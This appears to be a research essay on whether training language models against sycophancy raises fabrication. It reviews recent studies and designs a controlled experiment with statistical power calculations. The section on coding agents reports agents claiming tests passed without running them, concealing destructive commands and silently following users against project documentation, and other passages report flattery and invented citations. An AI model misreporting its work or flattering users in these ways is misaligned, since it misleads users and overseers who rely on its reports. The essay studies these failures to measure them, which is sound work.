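Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) wrote in the Russian magazine TechInsider about a Stanford study that had retested well-known findings on newer models. The article's headline translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". If fabrication had fallen while sycophancy rose, one might at first suspect that developers had traded one for the other.

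In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across release dates and estimated how much of the original effect remained by 30 September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

The relevant results are these:

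| Behaviour | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fabricating citations | Expired |
| Abandoning correct answers when challenged | Expired |
| Hallucinating in niche subjects | Weakened |
| Inventing the names of software packages | Weakened |
| Praise that follows the user's preference | Strengthened |

The best-known form of fabrication and the best-known form of factual sycophancy both declined, but praise, which need not contain a checkable falsehood, increased. Six of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception had expired. Only three of all 50 findings had strengthened, and they concerned praise, models that favour their own output when judging, and models that generate uneven random numbers.

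Invented citations have declined sharply. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated a citation, though some other recent models still fabricate them. In a blog post about the study, Stephen Turner (2026) describes the rate in frontier models as at or approaching zero.

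However, an effect can count as expired without having vanished. If the original rate was 55%, a finding would count as expired at 11%. The fitted trend can also reach that point while individual models still show a strong effect. Fabricated citations are unusually easy to train against, because a developer can check whether the work exists. But this can't fully explain why that effect expired, since invented software packages are also easy to check and had only weakened.

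The number of invented references in print can also grow while the rate per reply falls. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that non-existent ones rose sharply after researchers began using language models. The paper conservatively estimated 146,932 of them in 2025 alone. That total depends on how many people used the models and whether they checked the references. It also reflects the models available in 2025, not those of late 2026.

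Newer models fabricate fewer citations and yield less often, which counts against any trade-off strong enough to prevent progress on both. This doesn't show that the two failures have a common cause, because the newer models are also more capable and their developers may have trained against each failure separately.

### Newer models under pressure

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, also found that newer models resist users more. Parikh tested 38 models in four-turn scenes in which a user, for example, insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 or begged for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Only some of this is factual sycophancy, since a model that writes the doctor's note is complying with a request rather than agreeing with a false statement.

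A further test shows how much depends on wording. Parikh asked 45 models to judge choices with two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. The user either asked neutrally or stated a preference and added "right?". Within each line of models, the effect of "right?" changed sign over time:

| Line of models | Change in agreement, older models | Change in agreement, newer models |
|---|---|---|
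| GPT | +4 points | −28 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points |

When the user sought confirmation with "right?", older models agreed more often than they did on the neutral question, and newer models agreed less often. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points. The newest models would therefore seem contrarian in a study that used only "right?" and sycophantic in one that used only "maybe?", so the choice of wording could change the correlation a study finds between sycophancy and fabrication. Some of the difference may arise because "maybe?" makes the user's claim weaker and so easier to endorse.

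Parikh's tests of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs by themselves, come closest to comparing both failures. Parikh gave small programming tasks to 14 combinations of model and software. In some runs, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along without mentioning the contradiction. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (run in a program called OpenCode) went along without mentioning it in all six replies.

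Parikh also compared each agent's final message with the record of what it had done, and counted three behaviors together: claiming that tests had passed without running any, which is fabrication; concealing a destructive command; and editing files while saying almost nothing. Most combinations never did any of these. Such behavior appeared in five of 18 runs with Gemini CLI, Google's own program for running the model, and in two with Claude Code.

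Going along with users therefore varied from never to always, while misreporting was rare nearly everywhere, and Claude Code misreported twice without ever going along silently. We would expect this pattern if the failures were mostly independent. However, the numbers are tiny, and the misreporting count includes omissions as well as false claims. The surrounding software also matters, since Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in Gemini CLI but in all six in OpenCode.

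The same model can behave differently from one test to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic in its chat interface than ChatGPT-4o and did less to reinforce users' delusions. But when the researchers tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, the behaviour they measured reversed completely. Sycophancy and fabrication results collected months apart may therefore describe different systems, even if the model's name is the same.

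### Do the failures change at the same stage of training?

Comparing successive versions of one model removes some of these differences, because its size and basic design stay the same. If sycophancy and fabrication have a common cause, they should tend to change at the same stage of training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each major training stage. All three models went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and OLMo and Tülu then went through outcome-based training. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent.

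| Kind of sycophancy | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropping right answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropping right answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Echoing opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
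| Echoing opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social flattery and tact | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social flattery and tact | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social flattery and tact | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because sycophancy scores are already high before it begins. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. This challenges the view, held by most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that preference learning is the main cause.

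But the table also shows that sycophancy doesn't emerge at a single stage. Fine-tuning raised the sycophancy scores for opinions and social behaviour by 8 to 35 points in all three models. It also lowered their factual sycophancy, the rate at which they dropped right answers, by 8 to 18 points. A researcher who measured only flattery would conclude that fine-tuning makes models more sycophantic and miss the fall in factual sycophancy.

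The base models' high rates of dropping right answers may partly be a response to apparent evidence, because the test presents four rebuttals of increasing strength, some of which include arguments or citations. With the bare objection that Yao and colleagues used, post-training made models give in more, not less. So a training stage can appear to create or reduce factual sycophancy depending on how the user objects.

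Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in the training data. They computed a direction in each final model's activations that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model were fine-tuning datasets. But they derived the direction from questions about politics, philosophy and language research on which the user had stated an opinion, so the result may have little bearing on factual sycophancy.

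All three benchmarks measure sycophancy, so they can't show whether fabrication changed at the same stages. Other evidence suggests that outcome-based training may affect fabrication more than factual sycophancy. In the TruthRL experiments, the binary reward raised false answers by about 10 points in models without retrieval, as they almost stopped abstaining. In OLMo and Tülu, outcome-based training raised the rate of abandoning correct answers by only 4.1 and 0.6 points. However, the two studies used different models, questions and training data.

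## What experiment would show a real trade-off?

To test for a trade-off, researchers could train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same questions. Comparing existing models can't settle whether there is a trade-off, because models that differ in sycophancy usually differ in ability too. None of the studies described so far runs this test for both sycophancy and fabrication, but most parts of the experiment have precedents.

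### One model, four kinds of training

Take an assistant model small enough to train dozens of times, and train each copy on 2,000 examples:

| Copies | Examples against sycophancy | Examples against fabrication | Neutral examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Against sycophancy | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Against fabrication | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Against both | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

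The "no intervention" copies need training too, because almost any training can change how readily a model answers. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained three copies of a model to write short, plain replies, and three control copies on the same prompts with the unedited replies. On ambiguous questions to which the right response was "unknown", the short-reply copies answered 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more often than the original model, while the controls answered 1.4 to 1.6 points less often. The short style therefore raised the answer rate by an average of 0.8 points relative to the original model, but by 2.3 points relative to the controls.

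Every copy should also get the same amount of training. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, the joint training set for Llama-3.1-8B contained 1,211 pairs of replies and the anti-pressure set only 336, so the extra training could explain some of the difference in results.

The anti-sycophancy examples should include users who are right and users who bring evidence, or the model may learn to contradict people. Penalising only invented claims in the anti-fabrication examples could teach the model to agree evasively, so those examples should also penalise endorsing false claims.

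To vary the strength of the three interventions, the experiment would repeat them with 250 and 500 examples of each relevant kind and fill the remaining places with neutral examples. It would then repeat everything with a second training method, such as reinforcement learning after preference training. This gives ten conditions per method, and each needs several runs with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other random aspects of training.

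### Five sets of questions

The questions should ask for obscure names and dates and have the model write its own answers. Multiple-choice questions limit what a model can invent, and questions about popular myths would mix fabrications with common misconceptions.

| Test set | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | In what year did Adam Kalai finish his dissertation? | Taking displacement for a greater tendency to fabricate |
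| Unanswerable | The same question about a person who does not exist | Taking lost knowledge for a greater tendency to fabricate |
| User is wrong | "I think it was 2005" | Assuming that the training reduced sycophancy |
| User is right | "I think it was 2001" | Taking general contrariness for resistance to pressure |
| User has evidence | The user quotes the title page after a wrong answer | Taking stubbornness for resistance to pressure |

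The neutral set and the three sets with users should contain the same underlying questions, as in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which asked the same questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion. The evidence set should use questions that the original model got wrong, because if each trained copy had its own list of missed questions, the copies would be tested on different questions.

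A grader then labels each reply as a correct answer, a false claim of the model's own, a false claim adopted from the user, an abstention, or unreadable. Endorsing the user's false claim without repeating it counts as adopting it. Unreadable replies have their own label because counting them as abstentions would make a broken model look cautious.

The pressured prompts should use several wordings, because a single wording could make training look much more or less effective than it is. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two small models after they had answered trivia questions correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer 49.7% of the time when asked "Are you sure?" and 37.7% of the time when the user claimed to be upset. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 37.8% and 52.4%.

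Their grading also shows why abstentions need a separate count. Llama dropped its answer without giving another in 8.2% of conversations, and Qwen did so in 1.4%. Searching each reply for the text of the right answer missed many lapses, because a model can mention an answer while abandoning it ("it's not Mars, it's Venus"). Using a judge model instead raised the measured rate of lapses by about 18 points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. At first, the software that read the judge's verdicts looked for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect", which gave a very small model a perfect score on trivia.

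People should check a sample of the judge's decisions for every kind of training, because training a model can change how well the judge grades its text. Han used two automatic detectors to find required warnings in financial advice. Their agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, depending on which trained model had written the text.

### Did the model answer more often, or less accurately?

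A rise in fabrication on neutral questions can come from answering more questions or from giving worse answers. If a model answers a share A of the questions and a share E of those answers are false, its rate of false claims is AE. With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the change is exactly

A₁E₁ − A₀E₀ = E₀(A₁ − A₀) + A₁(E₁ − E₀)

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions and a quarter of its answers are false, so it makes false claims on 20% of all questions. If training makes it answer every question and a quarter of its answers are still false, that rate rises to 25%, entirely because the model answers more often. This suggests a lower threshold for answering, which a developer could raise again. If the model still answers 80% of questions but 31% of its answers are false, the rate also rises to about 25%, entirely because a larger share of its answers are false. This suggests that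 the model has lost knowledge or become worse at abstaining when its answer would be false.

Han applied the same identity to stereotyped answers in 17 comparisons between trained models and the original. The first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, and the second never exceeded 0.45, so training had mostly changed how often the models answered. But Han notes that the second term compares answers to different sets of questions, because training also changes which questions a model answers.

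Net rates can hide changes in individual answers too. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Singh compared two compressed versions of one model whose scores on 1,000 mathematics problems differed by 0.58 points. Between them, 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Researchers looking for displacement should therefore track each question and count how often the model stopped adopting a falsehood and invented one instead.

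### The training must first work

Suppose training against sycophancy leaves sycophancy at 40% and raises fabrication from 20% to 25%. This isn't a trade-off, because the developer can discard the training and return to 20% fabrication without increasing sycophancy.

Ma and colleagues apply the same principle, but they count any improvement, however small, as a success. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to resist pressure, its yielding on PopQA fell by 0.3 points (about one question) and its updating fell by about one point. They count this as a trade-off. Requiring a minimum improvement, fixed in advance, would exclude such cases.

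For this experiment, a reasonable set of rules for calling a result a real trade-off would be:

1. Compared with no intervention, training against sycophancy reduces adopted false claims by at least 10 points, and few replies are unreadable.
2. Fabrication on neutral or unanswerable questions rises by at least 5 points and rises further as the training gets stronger.
3. The rise appears under both training methods.
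4. Training against both failures does not remove it, when the copies are compared at the same rate of abstention.

The same rules apply to training against fabrication, except that the side effect to look for is a rise in adopted false claims. The second rule does not require a steady rise from the start, because weak training may not bring the model to its frontier.

The table shows what each of the five possible relations predicts about the model's own false claims.

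| Relation | After training against sycophancy | After training against both |
|---|---|---|
| True frontier | They rise with strength under both methods | Reducing one failure further still increases the other |
| Displacement | They rise when the user is wrong, but not on neutral questions | Abstentions replace them |
| Spillover | They change on neutral or unanswerable questions, perhaps under only one method | The harmful change shrinks or disappears |
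| Independence | They stay within a small margin on neutral and unanswerable questions | Each failure falls as much as when trained against alone |
| Common cause | They fall with strength on neutral and unanswerable questions | Both failures fall |

A fall in fabrication does not by itself show a common cause. The model may have become more cautious about everything, in which case it would also abstain more often on neutral questions that it used to answer correctly. The fall could also be helpful spillover, which should depend more on the method and the examples than a common cause would.

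The experiment can refute a trade-off more easily than it can prove one. A single recipe that reduces both failures below the supposed frontier, without making the model abstain more often, would disprove the trade-off. If every recipe tested fails to do this, a better one may still exist.

### How many questions?

Suppose the original fabrication rate, p₁, is 20%, and researchers want to detect a rise to a rate, p₂, of 25%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (called 80% power), the number of questions needed for each kind of training is

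n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions. It assumes that each kind of training gets its own questions. If all the copies answer the same questions, researchers can compare their answers question by question. About 625 questions would then be enough if a fifth of them changed between "false claim" and "no false claim" from one copy to another.

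Variants of one question don't count as separate questions in this calculation, because a model that answers one variant correctly tends to answer the others correctly too. Han's 8,139 test items came from only 264 templates. When Han treated the items as independent, all three style-trained copies differed significantly from the original model, but only one did when the analysis accounted for the shared templates.

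### More questions do not replace more training runs

A large test measures one trained copy precisely, but repeating the same training may produce a copy that scores differently. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three copies' average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation between runs was 4.4 points, while the usual margin of error for a test of that size was ±3.4 points. Some of the difference may come from formatting, because the lowest-scoring copy left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies.

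With three runs for each kind of training and a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 3.6 points, even with unlimited questions. A real 5-point rise in fabrication would often go undetected. Generating several sets of replies from one trained copy doesn't solve the problem either, because it measures only the randomness in generating replies. *SHARD* (2026) used this method because it takes less compute than retraining, and acknowledges this limitation.

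For a difference Δ and a standard deviation σ between runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the number of runs needed for each kind of training as

n = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂)σ / Δ]²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and z₂ depends on the power. At 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, and detecting a 5-point rise takes 13 runs if σ is 4.4 and three if it is 2. Three is too few in practice. The formula is optimistic for very small numbers, and a test that compares three runs with three by shuffling their labels can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however different they are. With four runs each, the minimum is 0.03.

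Fabrication rates may vary either more or less between runs than the Greek scores did. In one of Han's experiments, three runs of the same training changed the rate of answering by −0.6, +1.7 and −2.5 points, so a researcher with a single run could have reported either a rise or a fall. The experiment should therefore start by repeating the "no intervention" training several times to measure the variation. With ten conditions, two methods and four seeds, the full experiment takes 80 runs. With 13 seeds, it takes 260, which is practical only for a small model.

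### Showing that there is no side effect

If fabrication doesn't rise significantly, the two failures may be independent, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a rise. In *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call confusing these two cases one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* reports a test too small to rule out a substantial side effect. In one run with SmolLM3-3B, training cut sycophancy from 23% to 9%, while accuracy on 100 questions without a hint fell from 97% to 95%. The drop in accuracy was far from significant, but if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, a 90% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 6.6 percentage points to a rise of 2.6.

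Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether reducing one problem leaves the other nearly unchanged. As Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, they first choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, then test whether they can rule out effects at least that large in either direction. They can do so if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the chosen margin. If the margin is 5 points, an interval from −2 to +3 supports independence, while one from −2 to +8 is inconclusive.

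Researchers must choose the equivalence margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the smallest margin its data would satisfy. Any dataset will satisfy a wide enough margin, so the paper rightly treats the result as a bound on the possible effect rather than a demonstration of equivalence.

Equivalence tests can require a lot of data. If a share d of the questions change category between two copies, a test with margin m needs about

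n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

questions to have 80% power when there is truly no difference. (Singh gives the same formula with 0.84 in place of 1.282. That yields only 60% power, because the test must rule out both a rise and a fall.) If a fifth of the questions change category, a 5-point margin needs about 690 questions and a 2.5-point margin about 2,740. The number of training runs also grows roughly fourfold when the margin halves:

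| Standard deviation between runs | Runs to detect a 5-point rise | Runs to show equivalence within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 (4 is safer) | 3 (4 is safer) | 11 |
| 4.4 points | 13 | 14 | 54 |

Pandey came close to this design when he tested whether his anti-sycophancy training changed the models' internal signal of falsehood. He compared the trained models with untreated ones and with controls trained on neutral pairs, and set a margin of 0.05 in advance for the change in the classifier's score. The training clearly reduced sycophancy, and the score changed by less than 0.026. He also reports that the confidence intervals for the three conditions overlap, but this is weaker evidence than a confidence interval for the difference that lies inside the margin. Repeating the experiment with fabrication as the outcome would answer much of the question.

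### When researchers moved sycophancy up and down

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether less sycophantic models refuse more harmful requests. They fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 models on a mixture of sycophantic and ordinary replies. Like Tang and colleagues, they added a "sycophancy" direction during fine-tuning and removed it before testing. With the same training examples, this left the models less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did, and subtracting the direction instead of adding it left them more sycophantic.

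Refusal did not consistently change with sycophancy. In the largest model, sycophancy was 53.5 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, while refusal of harmful requests was 1.7 points higher, a difference of five of the 296 requests. In the smallest model, sycophancy was 43 points lower and refusal was also lower, by 7.1 points. When the researchers increased sycophancy, refusal barely changed in any of the models. Adding random directions sometimes raised refusal as much as adding the sycophancy direction did, so any increase in refusal may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

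The results differed when the user pressed the model to comply, for example by saying that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. The table shows how much the refusal rate changed under such pressure, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, compared with the original model | Added direction, compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | −7.8 | +17.6 |
| 9B | −25.3 | +14.5 |
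| 35B | −27.7 | +26.4 |

In the same 35B copy, refusal without pressure rose by only about 5 points. A side effect can be nearly absent on plain prompts and large on pressured ones, so the experiment on fabrication needs both. The direction of the effect also matters, because less sycophancy went with better behaviour under pressure.

This study is a useful precedent for the method but only indirect evidence about fabrication. Wang and colleagues measured flattery and excessive validation, and refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining on an unknown fact. They used one training seed per condition and no equivalence test. They also describe the training settings behind the gains under pressure as exploratory.

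They also had to limit the strength of the intervention. Strong interventions made some models repeat themselves or write unclear replies, which lowered the sycophancy score without making the models more independent. When choosing which copies to compare, they excluded any in which more than 4.5% of replies had these problems. The fabrication experiment needs a similar limit, because damage from its strongest training could otherwise be mistaken for a trade-off.

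### Can steering replace some of the training?

Steering takes much less compute than training, since the same weights work at every steering strength and there are no training seeds to vary. It could add a third method to the experiment if the steering direction really corresponds to sycophancy, but Aamir and Bin Adil show how easily researchers can be misled about this.

They looked for a direction that would predict, before a model replied to an objection, whether it would drop its correct answer. In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each example consisted of 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, a direction can separate almost any two groups, including groups chosen at random.

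Their protocol guards against this in five steps:

1. Find the direction using some questions and test it on others, because several conversations about one question are nearly copies of each other.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure, to see what score it gives when there is nothing to find.
3. Use the same procedure to find something known to be there, such as whether the prompt contains an objection at all.
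4. Set a minimum score in advance. They chose 0.70.
5. Intervene on the model only if the direction passes.

With the full data, the direction scored 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. It failed in both models, so the researchers did not try to steer with it. The procedure detected the presence of an objection perfectly, which suggests that it would have found a strong signal if there had been one where they looked.

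The result covers only two very small models and one position in the text, and larger models may well have a usable direction. The fourth step may also be too strict, because a direction that poorly predicts yielding might still reduce it. For the trade-off experiment, the more important check is whether steering reduces adopted false claims more than random directions of the same size do. If it doesn't, any accompanying change in fabrication isn't evidence of a trade-off.
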